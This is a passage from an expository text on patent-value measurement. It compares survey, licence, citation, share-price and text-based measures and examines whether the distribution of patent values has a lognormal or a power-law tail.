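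The comparison of inventors' and managers' estimates is reassuring about the typical patent but less so about the valuable ones. Inventors valued 18 of the 354 patents at more than €10 million, and managers valued 12 that highly. Neither group valued any patent at more than €300 million, so the comparison cannot be used to check the class that contributes half of the survey's average.

Inventors and managers also agreed much less on individual patents than they did overall. Their answers were within one class of each other for about two thirds of patents, but one class is roughly a threefold difference in value, and the largest disagreement was six classes. The published counts imply a correlation of only about 0.5 between the two sets of answers.

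Random errors of this kind make a distribution look more unequal than it is, because some ordinary patents receive very high values by mistake. If inventors and managers made independent errors of about the same size, half of the variation in the French answers was error. The σ of the true values would then be about 1.3 instead of 1.9, and in a lognormal distribution the top tenth of patents would hold 52 percent of the value instead of 73 percent.

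That correction is probably too strong. The project did not check who would fill in the forms it sent to companies, so managers may have guessed more than inventors did. The university royalties, which are free of such errors, are also very unequal. Still, the calculation is a good reason to rely more on the licence data than on the survey answers when judging how unequal patent values are.

### Why single patents look more unequal than drugs and companies

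In Scherer and colleagues' table, the top tenth of patents or licence bundles accounts for between 81 and 93 percent of the value, compared with around 60 percent for companies and about half for drugs. Several differences between the samples could explain the lower shares for companies and drugs, even if the underlying inventions are no more equal in value.

A patent is the narrowest unit in the table, and many products have several. When products combine patents of very different values, value is spread more evenly across products than across patents. If the values of single patents follow a lognormal distribution with σ = 2, and each drug combines five patents whose values are independent, the top tenth of patents holds 76 percent of the value, but the top tenth of drugs holds only a little over half. Combining patents in this way could therefore produce a gap as large as the one in the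 table.

The PatVal answers on linked patents suggest that pooling does less than this in practice. Gambardella and colleagues describe the groups as less skewed than single patents, and their histogram is more symmetrical, but the values are no closer together. By interpolation within the classes, the group at the upper quartile is worth about 24 times the group at the lower quartile, compared with 17 times for single patents. The top tenth of groups would hold about 89 percent of the total value, roughly the same share as for single patents.

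This may be because linked patents tend to succeed or fail together. It may also be because a company is likely to take out more patents around an invention that is doing well, which makes the most valuable groups larger.

The highest group values are doubtful, however. Inventors valued 1.8 percent of the groups at more than €3 billion. Even if every group were worth only the minimum of its value class, the average would be €89 million, compared with €10.5 million for a connected set in Gambardella's 2021 article. The survey did not check these answers against sales or profits. But the quartiles, which don't depend on the extreme answers, also show no narrowing.

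Estimates of drug profits may understate how unequal those profits are. Grabowski and Vernon had sales figures, not profits, and applied the same profit margin to every drug. Scherer and colleagues thought it plausible that the best-selling drugs had higher margins. Suppose the best-selling drug in a group has sales of €1 billion and the others have €1 billion between them. With the same margin for all, the best-seller earns half of the profit. If its margin is 50 percent and the others' is 35 percent, it earns about 59 percent.

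The drug samples also contain only drugs that reached the market, so the top-tenth shares of 48 and 55 percent describe differences among marketed drugs. A company estimating the odds for a research project also has to count the candidates that failed in the laboratory or in trials. If nine candidates in ten failed, the marketed drugs would make up the top tenth of all candidates and hold all of the value, however evenly it was spread among them.

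Measuring companies by investment returns removes some of the inequality in their value. Scherer and colleagues imagined setting aside $1,000 for each flotation, keeping it in the NASDAQ share index from January 1983 until the company went public, and then buying the company's shares at the market price. A company with an obviously brilliant product would already have been expensive on that day, so $1,000 would have bought a smaller part of it. The investment's later growth reflects only what the market had not foreseen, while the price of a patent in the surveys includes both the foreseeable part and the surprise. Venture funds also pay more for companies that already look promising.

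Even so, a few companies accounted for much of the value. The $110,000 invested in the 110 companies grew to $534,580 by the end of 1995, slightly more than the $501,908 it would have reached in the index. Shares in Adobe Systems, Concord Computing and Amgen made up $207,675 of the total, or 39 percent. The 35 companies that the exchange delisted contributed only $21,178. Even that figure is probably too high, because the researchers had to use each company's last reported price. Without Adobe, Concord and Amgen, the remaining companies would have returned about a third less than the index.

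The researchers thought their list of flotations was complete for the industries they covered, but they had missed Microsoft, which went public in March 1986. In their portfolio, $1,000 set aside for it would have grown to $129,958. They added Microsoft to their later analysis of share prices, but the 62 percent in the table excludes it. Including it would raise the top tenth's share to nearly 70 percent, and Microsoft alone would make up about a fifth of the portfolio's value.

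## Citation counts and stock-market reactions as measures of value

The owner surveys and university royalty records described so far each cover fewer than 10,000 patents. To estimate the value of every patent in a country, researchers use citations from later patents and the share prices of the companies that own the patents. These records already exist for millions of patents, but neither gives a patent's price, so both need to be checked against measures that come closer to it.

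### What a forward citation records

The front page of a patent lists earlier patents. If patent B cites patent A, then A is existing knowledge that B builds on and that B's owner cannot claim. A's forward citations are the citations it receives from later patents. Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005), in *Market value and patent citations*, explain that American applicants have a legal duty to disclose the earlier work they know about, but the patent examiner decides what goes on the final list. The examiner can add patents the inventor has never seen.

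A citation is therefore weak evidence that the later inventor learned from the cited patent. Hall and colleagues describe a survey in which inventors answered questions about patents that their own patents had cited and about similar, uncited patents. Their answers about the two groups differed clearly, but as many as half of the citations seemed to reflect no flow of knowledge, and only a quarter indicated a strong connection.

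Citations can indicate a patent's value because the follow-up research behind them costs money. If companies are still paying to develop an idea ten years after it was patented, the idea has probably proved valuable. But those companies may be the owner's rivals, so their spending is better evidence of social value than of the owner's profit.

Of roughly a million patents that Hall and colleagues studied, a quarter had no citations, 150,000 had one, and four had more than 200. A power law fitted to these counts has a tail index of 1.8, although a formal test would reject the fit.

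### Corrections for age and field

Patents receive citations for decades, so older ones have had more time to accumulate them. A 1993 patent with ten citations by 1996 is probably more important than a 1985 patent with eleven by then. To adjust for age, Hall and colleagues estimated what fraction of its 30-year citation total a patent usually receives in each year after grant. They then divided each patent's observed count by the fraction expected by its age. If patents usually receive 30 percent of their citations in the first six years, a six-year-old patent with six citations has an estimated 30-year total of 20.

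The correction fails for the youngest patents. A patent with no citations after two years has an estimated total of zero, even if it is later cited heavily. Hall and colleagues therefore concentrated on 1979 to 1988, the years for which their data were most complete, and warned that citations can never be used to evaluate very recent inventions. Patents also cite more earlier patents than they used to, which makes each citation less informative, and the study did not correct for this.

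A simpler method divides a patent's citations by the average for patents granted in the same year. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017) use it in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, alongside their own measure based on share prices. They also compare patents within the same technology class and year.

Citation counts need to be corrected for field because patents cite one another more often in some fields than in others. Abrams, Akcigit and Grennan (2013), in *Patent Value and Citations*, studied the licence revenue of companies that buy patents to license them. On the study's scaled figures, patents on information storage earned an average of $623,000 and collected 6.6 citations while the companies held them. Patents on information processing earned $236,000 and collected 14.0. Raw citation counts would rank these two fields in the wrong order. Comparing patents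 only within their field avoids that mistake but also discards any real difference in value between fields.

### CT scanners and social value

Most tests compare citations with private value. Trajtenberg (1990), in *A Penny for Your Quotes*, compared them with social value, using 456 American patents on CT scanners.

His estimates of social value came from his earlier study of demand. It used the prices and features of the scanners on the market between 1973 and 1982, and their sales to American hospitals, to estimate how much buyers valued improvements such as greater speed. He calculated the value of a year's innovation as the gain to a buyer from choosing among that year's scanners instead of the previous year's, multiplied by the number of present and expected future buyers. The manufacturers' combined profits over the period were about zero, so the buyers' gain was the whole social value.

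Trajtenberg compared this social-value series with a simple count of patents and a count that weights each patent by one plus the number of citations it received from other CT patents. For patents owned by scanner makers and applied for three months earlier, the correlation with social value was 0.13 for the simple count and 0.76 for the weighted one. The simple count followed research spending, with a correlation of up to 0.93, so it is a better measure of research effort than of the value of the results.

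Trajtenberg's test has only ten observations, one for each year. The years 1974 and 1976 contributed 79 percent of the decade's total gain, while the number of patents peaked in 1977. Weighting patents by citations helps because it shifts the count about seventeen months earlier. The first patent received 72 citations, while those from 1980 averaged 0.3. Trajtenberg checked whether age alone could explain this difference. If each new patent had cited earlier CT patents at random, the first would have received about 6 citations, and a statistical test firmly rejected that explanation, even without the first patent. The result is good evidence that citations identify the years when the important inventions came, but much weaker evidence about which of two patents from the same year was worth more.

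Trajtenberg also found that citation counts tracked the gain per buyer more closely when heavily cited patents got more than proportional weight. Raising each patent's citations to the power 1.3 before adding them up increased the correlation from 0.69 to 0.81. By his table of citation counts, the exponent also raises the top tenth of patents' share of the weighted count from about 40 percent to about 55 percent. Ten observations are too few to estimate the exponent precisely, so the 55 percent figure is only a rough guide.

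### Company value and reported value

Hall and colleagues tested citations on a much larger scale, using more than half a million patents owned by publicly traded American manufacturers. They examined how the ratio of a company's market value to its physical assets varied with its research spending, patents per dollar of research and citations per patent. An extra citation per patent was associated with a market value about 3 percent higher.

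Citations were associated with higher company value only among companies averaging at least seven per patent. Companies averaging five or six were worth no more than those with fewer. Compared with what their research and patents would predict, companies averaging 7 to 10 were worth 10 percent more, those averaging 11 to 20 were worth 35 percent more, and the 143 companies averaging over 20 were worth 54 percent more.

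Market value also rose before the citations arrived. Citations that were unpredictable from a patent's past record had about four times the effect on market value of predictable ones, which suggests that investors could recognize a good invention years before its citations accumulated.

The source of a citation mattered too. A company's market value was 4.3 percent higher if each of its patents received one more citation from outsiders, and 10 percent higher if the extra citation came from the company's own later patents. This fits the distinction between private and social value, since a company that builds on its own idea keeps more of the benefit. The extra gain from a company's own citations shrank as its portfolio grew and disappeared at about 1,000 patents.

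These comparisons are between companies, and Hall and colleagues chose not to control for each company's lasting characteristics, partly because research intensity is one of them and changes slowly. An excellent research staff or a strong market position could therefore raise both citations and market value, so the 3 percent is an association, not the effect of a citation.

Harhoff, Narin and colleagues compared citations to individual patents with the selling prices that owners had reported for 964 inventions. Patents with higher reported values had more citations, and Hall and colleagues summarize the result as about $1 million per citation. Abrams and colleagues call the correlation positive but noisy, so this average can't be used to price an individual patent. It is especially unsuitable for patents that lapsed early, because the survey covered only full-term patents.

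### When valuable patents have few citations

Abrams and colleagues had data on licence revenue for tens of thousands of patents between 2006 and 2015, a much larger set of payments than the university royalties in the previous section. To protect the companies' confidentiality, they rescaled the figures so that the average patent earned $30,000 a year. On that scale, the mean patent earned about $236,000 in total and the median $48,000. If revenue were lognormal, this ratio of mean to median would give the top tenth of patents about 69 percent of the total.

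Citations rose with revenue among lower-earning patents but fell among the highest-earning ones, forming an inverted U. The overall correlation was still positive because of the less valuable patents.

Abrams and colleagues propose strategic patenting as the explanation. Ordinarily, a good invention attracts others who improve on it and cite it. But the owner of a very profitable product has reason to surround it with further patents that keep competitors out, and if competitors stay away, they file fewer patents that would cite the original. The pattern should then be strongest where there is most to protect. They found evidence of this in fast-growing fields and among patents whose owners had filed follow-on applications from the same original filing.

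Caution is warranted because the patents come mainly from information technology, and the companies had often bought them in bundles of hundreds. Abrams and colleagues left out income from lawsuits, but the remaining revenue is still what a licensing company could negotiate, which may differ from what the patent was worth to a manufacturer. Kogan and colleagues found that value rose steadily with citations in their own data, with no downturn, and suggested that the difference came from the samples.

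If the downturn holds more widely, citations are least reliable for the most valuable patents, which matter most for measuring a heavy tail. Patents of apparently little value can also be heavily cited. Kogan and colleagues give the example of a 2001 IBM patent on a system for reserving an aeroplane toilet. It has 21 citations, enough to put it in the top fifth of its year, but IBM has let it lapse.

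### Share prices in the days after a grant

Kogan and colleagues estimate a dollar value for each patent. The American patent office issues patents on Tuesdays and publishes the list the same day. Trading in the owner's shares increases slightly over the following two days, so the researchers took the company's return from Tuesday to Thursday and subtracted the return on the whole market.

Most of that remaining return, R, has nothing to do with the patent. They treated R as the sum of v, the patent's value as a fraction of the company's value, and unrelated noise. They assumed that the noise follows a bell curve and that v follows a bell curve cut off at zero, because a patent cannot have negative value. To estimate how much of the variation in R came from patent news, they compared how much returns varied on grant days and on other days. Returns varied only slightly more on grant days,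 which implied that patent news accounts for roughly 1.5 percent of the variation.

The estimated value of a patent is then

value = 1 / (1 − π) × E[v | R] × M / N.

Here E[v | R] is the average v consistent with the observed return, M is the company's market value on the day before the grant, N is the number of patents the company received that day, and π is the chance of approval that investors had already priced in. With π at 56 percent, the announcement adds only the remaining 44 percent of the patent's value to the company's market value, so the researchers multiplied the result by 2.27.

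Because the signal is so weak, the filter changes the returns drastically. Take a company whose three-day returns normally vary with a standard deviation of 4 percent:

| Return after the grant | Part attributed to the patent |
|---|---|
| +10% | 0.44% |
| 0% | 0.38% |
| −10% | 0.34% |

The filter gives a patent a positive value even when the shares fall sharply, and it also shrinks genuine surprises. In November 2001 Amazon's shares rose 34 percent in the two days after it received a patent on recommendations based on shopping carts, adding $900 million to its market value. If the noise in its three-day returns had a standard deviation of 10 percent, the filter would attribute only about 1.2 percentage points of that rise to the patent.

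Some tests support the stock-market measure. When Kogan and colleagues gave each patent a random false grant date in the same year, repeating this 500 times, the link between value and later citations disappeared, so the true dates carry information. An increase of one standard deviation in the total value of a company's patents was associated with 2.5 to 4.6 percent more growth over five years. When the value of competitors' patents rose by one standard deviation, a company that did not innovate grew 2.7 to 5.1 percent less over the same period. Citation-weighted counts of competitors' patents showed no similar slowdown. Share prices are therefore the better guide to private value for whole companies, where errors in individual patents partly cancel out.

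### How much of the inequality comes from company size

Suppose two companies both have a filtered return of 0.38 percent. One has a market value of $100 million and received one patent that day, which the formula values at about $870,000. The other has a market value of $10 billion and received five patents, which the formula values at about $17 million each. The twentyfold difference comes entirely from market value (M) and the number of patents received that day (N).

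The published distribution shows the same effect on 1.8 million patents. Between the 1st and 99th percentiles, the filtered return rises about tenfold, from 0.11 to 1.07 percent, while the dollar value rises about 12,000-fold, from $10,000 to $121 million in 1982 prices. If both distributions are roughly lognormal above the median, the top tenth of patents would hold about a quarter of the summed filtered returns and nearly 60 percent of the dollar value.

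Regressions in the same study support this. Citations, together with technology class and year, explained 20 percent of the variation in the logarithm of value. Adding company size raised this to 71 percent, and allowing a separate level for each company in each year raised it to 95 percent. The measure is therefore of little use for identifying a company's most valuable patent. Patents granted to one company on the same day have identical values by construction.

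In these regressions, citations also explain little of the variation in patent value. A patent with 90 citations (the 99th percentile) has an estimated value about 60 percent higher than one with 5 (the median). The difference falls to about 31 percent after controlling for company size, and to only 1 percent among one company's patents from the same year. By comparison, a patent at the 99th percentile of value is worth 38 times the median. Noise in the share-price measure accounts for part of the weak relation, so the comparison does not show that citations are useless.

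Some of the inequality that patent values inherit from firm size may be real. A large company can apply an invention to more sales, so a pump seal is worth more to a firm that supplies a whole continent. But the method cannot distinguish this from an artifact of the calculation, because it scales every patent's estimated value by the size of its owner.

The estimates also depend on the assumed distributions. The method assumes that the share of signal in returns is the same for every company, so on a day with no unusual return, a company with shares twice as volatile gets patent values twice as high. When the researchers let the bell curve for v have a different centre, the median value fell from $3.2 million to $1.8 million. When they replaced the curve with an exponential distribution, or used heavier-tailed curves for both v and the noise, the filtered returns had a correlation of 84 to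 89 percent with the originals. These correlations are reassuring about which patents rank high, but they provide little evidence of how far the top ones lie above the rest.

Kogan and colleagues describe their estimated distribution of patent values as fat-tailed and consistent with earlier surveys. Much of that result comes from company size and their assumptions, so it is weak independent confirmation of the surveys.

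Vigil and Zhang calculated top-tenth shares by field from a later version of the data, which covers 2.8 million patents up to 2019.

| Field | Top-tenth share, share prices | Top-tenth share, French renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 57% | 55% |
| Chemicals | 60% | 61% |
| Mechanical | 52% | 76% |
| Electronics | 60% | 80–86% |

The fields differ much less than in Schankerman's renewal data. Vigil and Zhang also found that the shares barely changed between electronics as a whole and its subfields, and took this as evidence that a broad field can be used in place of a narrow one. Company size could also explain the similarity. If much of the spread comes from the mix of large and small owners, narrower groups of patents will show a similar spread whatever the inventions are worth.

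The method also covers only the 31 percent of American patents since 1926 that could be matched to a listed company. *Patent–CRSP match, 1926-2017*, by Stoffman, Woeppel and Yavuz, extended the data by seven years but kept the same restriction. The data therefore exclude patents held by individuals, start-ups that never went public, and universities, whose licence royalties were among the most unequal in the previous section.

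### Comparing the text of patents

*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021) compares the wording of patents instead of using citations or share prices. A patent scores highly if its text is unlike that of earlier patents and similar to that of later ones. A patent that introduces the vocabulary of a new field would score well, but a routine improvement would not, because its text also resembles earlier patents. The score does not depend on an examiner's choice of citations or on the size of the owner. However, it measures novelty and influence rather than monetary value, so an obscure but profitable patent could score low.

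The table compares these measures with the renewal fees, surveys and licences of the earlier sections.

| Measure | Closest to | Strongest on | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal fees | Private value of the patent right | Low and middling values | Differences far above the last fee |
| Owner surveys | Private value of the patent right or the invention | High values, in money | Errors of memory and judgement |
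| Licence income | The part of private value that licensees pay | Actual payments, including very large ones | Inventions that nobody licenses |
| Forward citations | Influence on later inventions | Millions of older patents in one field | Recent patents, and profitable ones that deter followers |
| Share prices | Private value to listed companies | Total value of a company's patents | Differences among one company's patents, and unlisted owners |
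| Text similarity | Novelty and influence | Patents that open new fields | Value in money |

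## Deciding between a lognormal and a power-law tail

Surveys, licence records and renewal models all indicate that a small share of patents holds most of the value. The likely value of the best patent in a very large collection is less certain, because it depends on the shape of the far tail. In the first section's example, a lognormal with σ = 2 and a power law with a tail index of 1.13 gave the top tenth of patents nearly the same share of the value. Among 1,000 patents, the best would be worth roughly 65 times the mean under the lognormal and 52 times under the power law. Among a million, it would be worth about 1,800 times the mean under the lognormal and 23,000 times under the power law.

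Researchers have money values for hundreds or thousands of patents and want to draw conclusions about millions. Over the range those samples cover, the lognormal and power-law curves nearly coincide. Clauset and colleagues warn about the same problem with major earthquakes and meteor impacts, where two curves that fit the records equally well can give enormously different odds for events larger than any on record.

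### Straight lines on a rank plot

The oldest method is to draw the rank plot on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line by least squares and use the slope as the tail index. As the first section explained, the plot can look straight even when the tail does not follow a power law. The method can also go wrong when the tail does follow one.

Clauset and colleagues simulated 10,000 values from a power law with a tail index of 1.5. (They report exponents, which are one higher than the tail indices given here.) Fitting a line to a histogram of the values gave an index of 0.39 with bins of equal width and 0.19 with bins that widened as values rose. The regression's reported margins of error were only 0.05 and 0.02, so the output showed no sign of a problem. Fitting a line to the rank plot gave a much closer estimate of 1.487, but the actual error was about forty times the reported error of 0.0003.

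The margins of error are wrong because the regression formula assumes that the points have independent errors. On a rank plot, neighbouring points have correlated errors because the count at rank 11 includes every case in the count at rank 10, plus one more.

*Zipf Law and the Firm Size Distribution* (Bottazzi, Pirino and Tamagni, 2014) compares the methods that economists use on company sizes. In small samples, the ordinary rank regression gives slopes that are too low. One correction for this bias subtracts a half from every rank before taking logarithms, and puts the standard error at α√(2/k) for a tail index α estimated from k cases. Even so, Bottazzi and colleagues call all such regressions "unreliable and basically useless" for formal inference. They review a study of the 500 largest listed American companies in each year from 1978 to 2004. For these companies, the corrected regression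 gave an average index of 0.87, which implies an infinite mean, while the method they recommend gave about 1.1, which implies a finite one.

### The Hill estimator

The recommended method is the Hill estimator, named after the statistician who published it in 1975. If values above a cut-off x_min follow a power law, the logarithm of x / x_min has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/α. The estimate of α is therefore one divided by the average logarithm:

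α = k / [ln(x₁/x_min) + ln(x₂/x_min) + … + ln(x_k/x_min)],

where k is the number of cases above the cut-off.

The ten patents from the first section were worth, in thousands of euros, 10,000, 900, 400, 200, 120, 80, 50, 30, 15 and 5. With the cut-off at 80, five patents lie above it:

| Value | Value divided by 80 | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 125 | 4.83 |
| 900 | 11.25 | 2.42 |
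| 400 | 5 | 1.61 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 120 | 1.5 | 0.41 |

The logarithms average about 2.04, so the estimated tail index is 1 / 2.04, or 0.49. The standard error is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of cases, which is 0.22 here. With five cases, we can't rule out an index of 0.2 or 0.9. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 cases for a reliable estimate.

Because the formula uses logarithms, a single extreme value has limited influence on the estimated index. If the top patent had been worth €2 million instead of €10 million, the average of the ten would have fallen from €1.18 million to €380,000, while the index would have risen only from 0.49 to 0.58.

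The formula finds the best power law for the cases above the cut-off, so it gives an index even for data that don't follow a power law. It doesn't test whether that power law fits.

### Where the tail begins

The analyst has to choose the cut-off above which to fit the power law, and this choice can affect the result more than any other. If the cut-off is too low, the estimate includes ordinary cases that don't follow the power law. If it is too high, too few cases remain. Analysts often pick the point by eye, either where the rank plot starts to look straight or where the estimated index stops changing as the cut-off rises. Others keep the top tenth of cases.

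Clauset and colleagues prefer an automatic rule. For each possible cut-off, they fit a power law and measure the largest vertical gap between the fitted curve and the data, both expressed as shares of the cases above the cut-off. They then keep the cut-off with the smallest gap. Applied to the ten patents, the rule works out as follows:

| Cut-off | Patents above it | Estimated index | Largest gap |
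|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 5 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.29 |

The rule gives 80, but it needs far more data than this to work well. In simulations designed to be difficult, Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 cases above the true cut-off to locate it accurately.

### Comparing the two fits

The next step is to check whether the fitted power law is plausible. Clauset and colleagues simulate thousands of data sets from it, fit a power law to each, and count how often the simulated data lie further from their own fit than the real data lie from theirs. They reject the power law if this happens in a tenth of the simulations or fewer. With 100 cases or fewer, the test typically fails to reject the power law even when the values come from a lognormal or an exponential.

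Surveys that record values in ranges lose more information. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) applies a similar test to grouped values from a lognormal with σ = 2. The test rejected the power law only when more than about 300 values lay above the cut-off. About 11 percent of that lognormal lies above the cut-off, so a researcher would need roughly 2,800 patents to have 300 in the tail.

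Passing this test means only that the power law has survived, since a lognormal might fit equally well. A *likelihood ratio test* compares the two directly. For each case above the cut-off, the analyst takes the logarithm of the probability density under the fitted power law and subtracts the same quantity under the fitted lognormal. The sum of these differences, R, is positive if the power law fits better and negative if the lognormal does. To judge whether the sign could be luck, the analyst calculates

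R / (s√n),

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of cases. If the two forms fit equally well, this ratio lies between −1.64 and 1.64 nine times in ten, so a result inside that range leaves the matter undecided.

Clauset and colleagues used these tests on 24 datasets that others had described as power laws, including city populations, wars and book sales. The power law was plausible for 17 of them, but they judged it truly convincing only for the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, and even there the likelihood ratio test could not distinguish the power law from a lognormal. They could rule out the lognormal for only one dataset, the sizes of files sent over the web, and the power law didn't fit that one either.

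One of the 24 data sets, citations to 415,229 scientific papers published in 1981, is close to the subject of inventions. The automatic rule set the cut-off at 160 citations, which left 3,455 papers in the tail, and the estimated tail index was 2.16. Earlier researchers had reported 1.9 and 1.5 for the same data. The likelihood ratio was −0.14, almost a tie, so even a tail of this size was not enough to choose between a lognormal and a power law.

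### The dispute over patent values

Harhoff and colleagues fitted three distributions to the values that owners had reported for full-term German patents: a lognormal with two parameters, a pure power law with one, and a Singh–Maddala distribution with three. The Singh–Maddala distribution curves through the middle values and approaches a power law at the top. They compared the fits on plots and by maximum likelihood, and the lognormal did best.

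*Patent Citations, the Value of Innovations and Technological Trajectories*, a draft paper by Sanditov (2005), reports that the comparison counted every patent worth more than DM 23,000 as part of the tail. That amount lies inside the lowest of the survey's five value classes, so the tail included patents of quite ordinary value. A pure power law was unlikely to fit well over such a wide range, because its rank plot has to be straight throughout. Its poorer fit is good evidence about the distribution as a whole but weak evidence about the highest values.

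The poorer fit of the Singh–Maddala form is more informative, because that form could have matched both a curved body and a power-law tail. But any gain from a better fit at the top would have come from a small number of patents, which maximum likelihood weights no more heavily than the same number of low-value ones.

Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, reached a different conclusion by concentrating on the highest values. They used citations to European and American patents, Trajtenberg's CT scanner patents, inventors' valuations from the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and Harvard's licence income. For the citations and licence income they used the Hill estimator and calculated the cut-offs from the data with a formula. The Dutch and British valuations were grouped into classes, so they used maximum likelihood for grouped data and tried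 several definitions of the tail.

Silverberg and Verspagen found that the distributions look roughly lognormal overall but have fatter tails. The tail index was between 3 and 5 for citations and between about 0.6 and 1 for monetary value. The working-paper version of the study, Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), gave around 0.7 for monetary value. With an index that low, the average value of an invention might not be finite, and a later section applies this to totals. According to Sanditov, Silverberg and Verspagen argue in the working paper that a power law fits the tail better than a lognormal once the analyst sets the lower bound correctly.

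The two teams therefore agree about most of the distribution but disagree about the top, where the answer depends on the cut-off and on a small number of cases. A low estimated tail index doesn't by itself establish a power law, because lognormal data can also produce a low estimate.

### A lognormal that looks like a power law

A lognormal fitted to French electronics patents in Schankerman's renewal study has a σ of about 2.12, so the most valuable tenth of the patents holds Φ(2.12 − 1.28), or about 80 percent, of their total value.

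On a rank plot, the slope of this lognormal at a point z standard deviations above the middle is

φ(z) / (σ × [1 − Φ(z)]),

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The table gives this slope at four points, together with the index that the Hill estimator would give in a very large sample with the cut-off at that point.

| Cut-off | Value relative to the median | Slope at that point | Hill estimate for all cases above |
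|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 4 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Top tenth | 15 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Top hundredth | 139 | 1.26 | 1.39 |
| Top thousandth | 700 | 1.59 | 1.70 |

Suppose a researcher fits a line to the top 75 of 300 such patents. The curve's slope reaches 1 only at about rank 13, in the top 4 percent or so. The other 62 points lie on the flatter part of the curve, so the fitted line is likely to have a slope below 1. The researcher might then conclude that the mean is infinite, when it is finite, at about nine and a half times the median.

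As the cut-off rises, the estimated tail exponent settles at one value if the tail is a power law but keeps rising if it is lognormal. A researcher with 300 patents can't raise the cut-off very far, because the top 1% contains only three patents.

A lognormal tail can look like a power law even in a large sample. Rodríguez Navarro and Brito (2018), in *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs*, drew citation counts for 150,000 papers from a lognormal with σ = 1.1 and fitted a power law to the part of the tail between 50 and 400 citations. The top 1 percent, 1,500 papers, followed the fitted line closely, except for about the 20 most cited.

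The same effect could account for the high tail indices of citations. For a lognormal with σ = 1.1, the Hill estimate is about 2.7 in the top 1%, 3.3 in the top 0.1% and 3.8 in the top 0.01%. Patent offices have enough records to estimate the index that far up the tail, so indices of 3 to 5 would be unsurprising if patent citations had a similar spread. Money values may then have lower indices, of 0.6 to 1, because they are more unequal and the citation data go further up the tail. The difference is not evidence that either one follows a power law.

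### Slopes in the payment and survey data

Scherer and colleagues fitted lines to the rank plots of the eight data sets in the earlier section on surveys and payments, once for all cases and again for the upper tail, which they set as close to the top quarter as the data allowed. The slope was steeper in the tail in every set, as it would be for a lognormal. The plots based on individual values also curved downward, despite the one German patent worth about a billion marks.

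The standard errors in the table below come from the α√(2/k) formula, which is only a rough guide for data recorded in classes. For each set, the last column gives the Hill estimate for the lognormal with the same top-tenth share, calculated over the same fraction of cases.

| Data set | Slope, all cases | Slope, upper tail | Cases in the tail | Rough standard error | Lognormal with the same top-tenth share |
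|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 0.42 | 0.87 | 81 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| US-origin patents | 0.32 | 0.43 | 63 | 0.08 | 0.69–0.74 |
| Harvard licences | 0.41 | 0.71 | 30 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Six universities' licences, by year | 0.50–0.52 | 0.61–0.65 | 153–233 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.43–0.49 |
| Venture Economics start-ups | 0.60 | 0.97 | 136 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Horsley Keogh start-ups | 0.77 | 0.90 | 285 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
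| Stock-market flotations | 0.44 | 0.82 | 13 | 0.32 | not comparable |
| Drugs launched in the 1970s | 0.43 | 1.22 | 23 | 0.36 | 1.21 |
| Drugs launched 1980–84 | 0.41 | 1.36 | 17 | 0.47 | 1.35 |

The flotation figures have no lognormal counterpart because the top-tenth share covers 110 companies and the slope only the 53 that survived.

The patents, licences and start-ups all have tail slopes between 0.43 and 0.97, and only the drugs exceed 1. A power-law tail with an index below 1 would have an infinite mean, but the slopes in the last column closely match most of the measured ones, including the contrast between drugs and patents, without any power law. The drug slopes are within one standard error of 1, so they don't establish on their own that drug profits have a finite mean.

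The match is less exact than it looks. A regression on a large lognormal sample gives slopes roughly 15 to 30 percent higher than the Hill estimate, although the small-sample bias runs the other way. After allowing for that, some measured slopes, such as that for the Horsley Keogh start-ups, are lower than a lognormal would give, so the tail could be somewhat heavier. The researchers also assumed a lognormal when they interpolated some of the top-tenth shares, so the comparison is partly circular for those data sets.

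The American patents are the clearest exception, with a slope of 0.43 where a lognormal would give about 0.7. They are also the set whose most valuable class had no upper limit. The royalties from the six universities have tails that are, if anything, thinner than a lognormal's.

A curved plot doesn't rule out an underlying power law either. Scherer and colleagues generated three sets of 200 values from a power law with an index of 0.5. Since one patent can make another more or less valuable, they then added to each value a random fraction, positive or negative, of the values on either side. The straight rank plot became distinctly curved, because the largest values raised or lowered their small neighbours a great deal but were hardly affected by them. When all the fractions were positive, the plot curved only slightly.

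### A survey tail that does not steepen

The best evidence for a tail heavier than lognormal may come from the PatVal survey of inventors. About 32.4 percent of the answers were above €1 million, 7.3 percent above €10 million and 1.6 percent above €100 million. About 22 percent of the answers above €1 million were also above €10 million, and about 22 percent of those were above €100 million, which corresponds to a tail index of about 0.65 at both steps.

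The lognormal with a σ of 2, which the earlier section compared with these answers, puts about 32 percent of patents above €1 million, 5.4 percent above €10 million and 0.3 percent above €100 million. This means that 17 percent of the patents above €1 million are also above €10 million, but only 5 percent of those above €10 million are also above €100 million. The survey has more than a hundred answers above €100 million, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why the answers differ from this lognormal.

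The index of 0.65 falls within the range that Silverberg and Verspagen report for monetary values, and it holds over a factor of 100. Unchecked answers and the deliberate inclusion of important patents weaken this evidence. If one inventor in a hundred gave the value of a whole product line instead of the patent, those mistakes would be enough to explain most of the answers above €100 million. Licence royalties, which are actual payments, don't show a tail this heavy relative to their spread, although there are far fewer royalty figures.

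### Power laws in other quantities

Some studies do find power laws in patent data, but in the number of patent applications per applicant rather than the value of each patent. O'Neale and Hendy (2018), in *Power Law Distributions of Patents as Indicators of Innovation*, counted the European patent applications each applicant filed in each of 22 countries. They used the fitting methods of Clauset and colleagues, and the power law passed the test in 18 countries. The tail index ranged from 0.66 in Japan, where the fit was poor, to 1.37 in Poland.

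These indices resemble the ones for money, but they describe the number of patents per applicant and give no information about the value of each patent. If every patent in a country were worth exactly €100,000, a few large companies would still hold most of the patents, and both the number of patents per applicant and the total value of each applicant's patents would still follow a power law.

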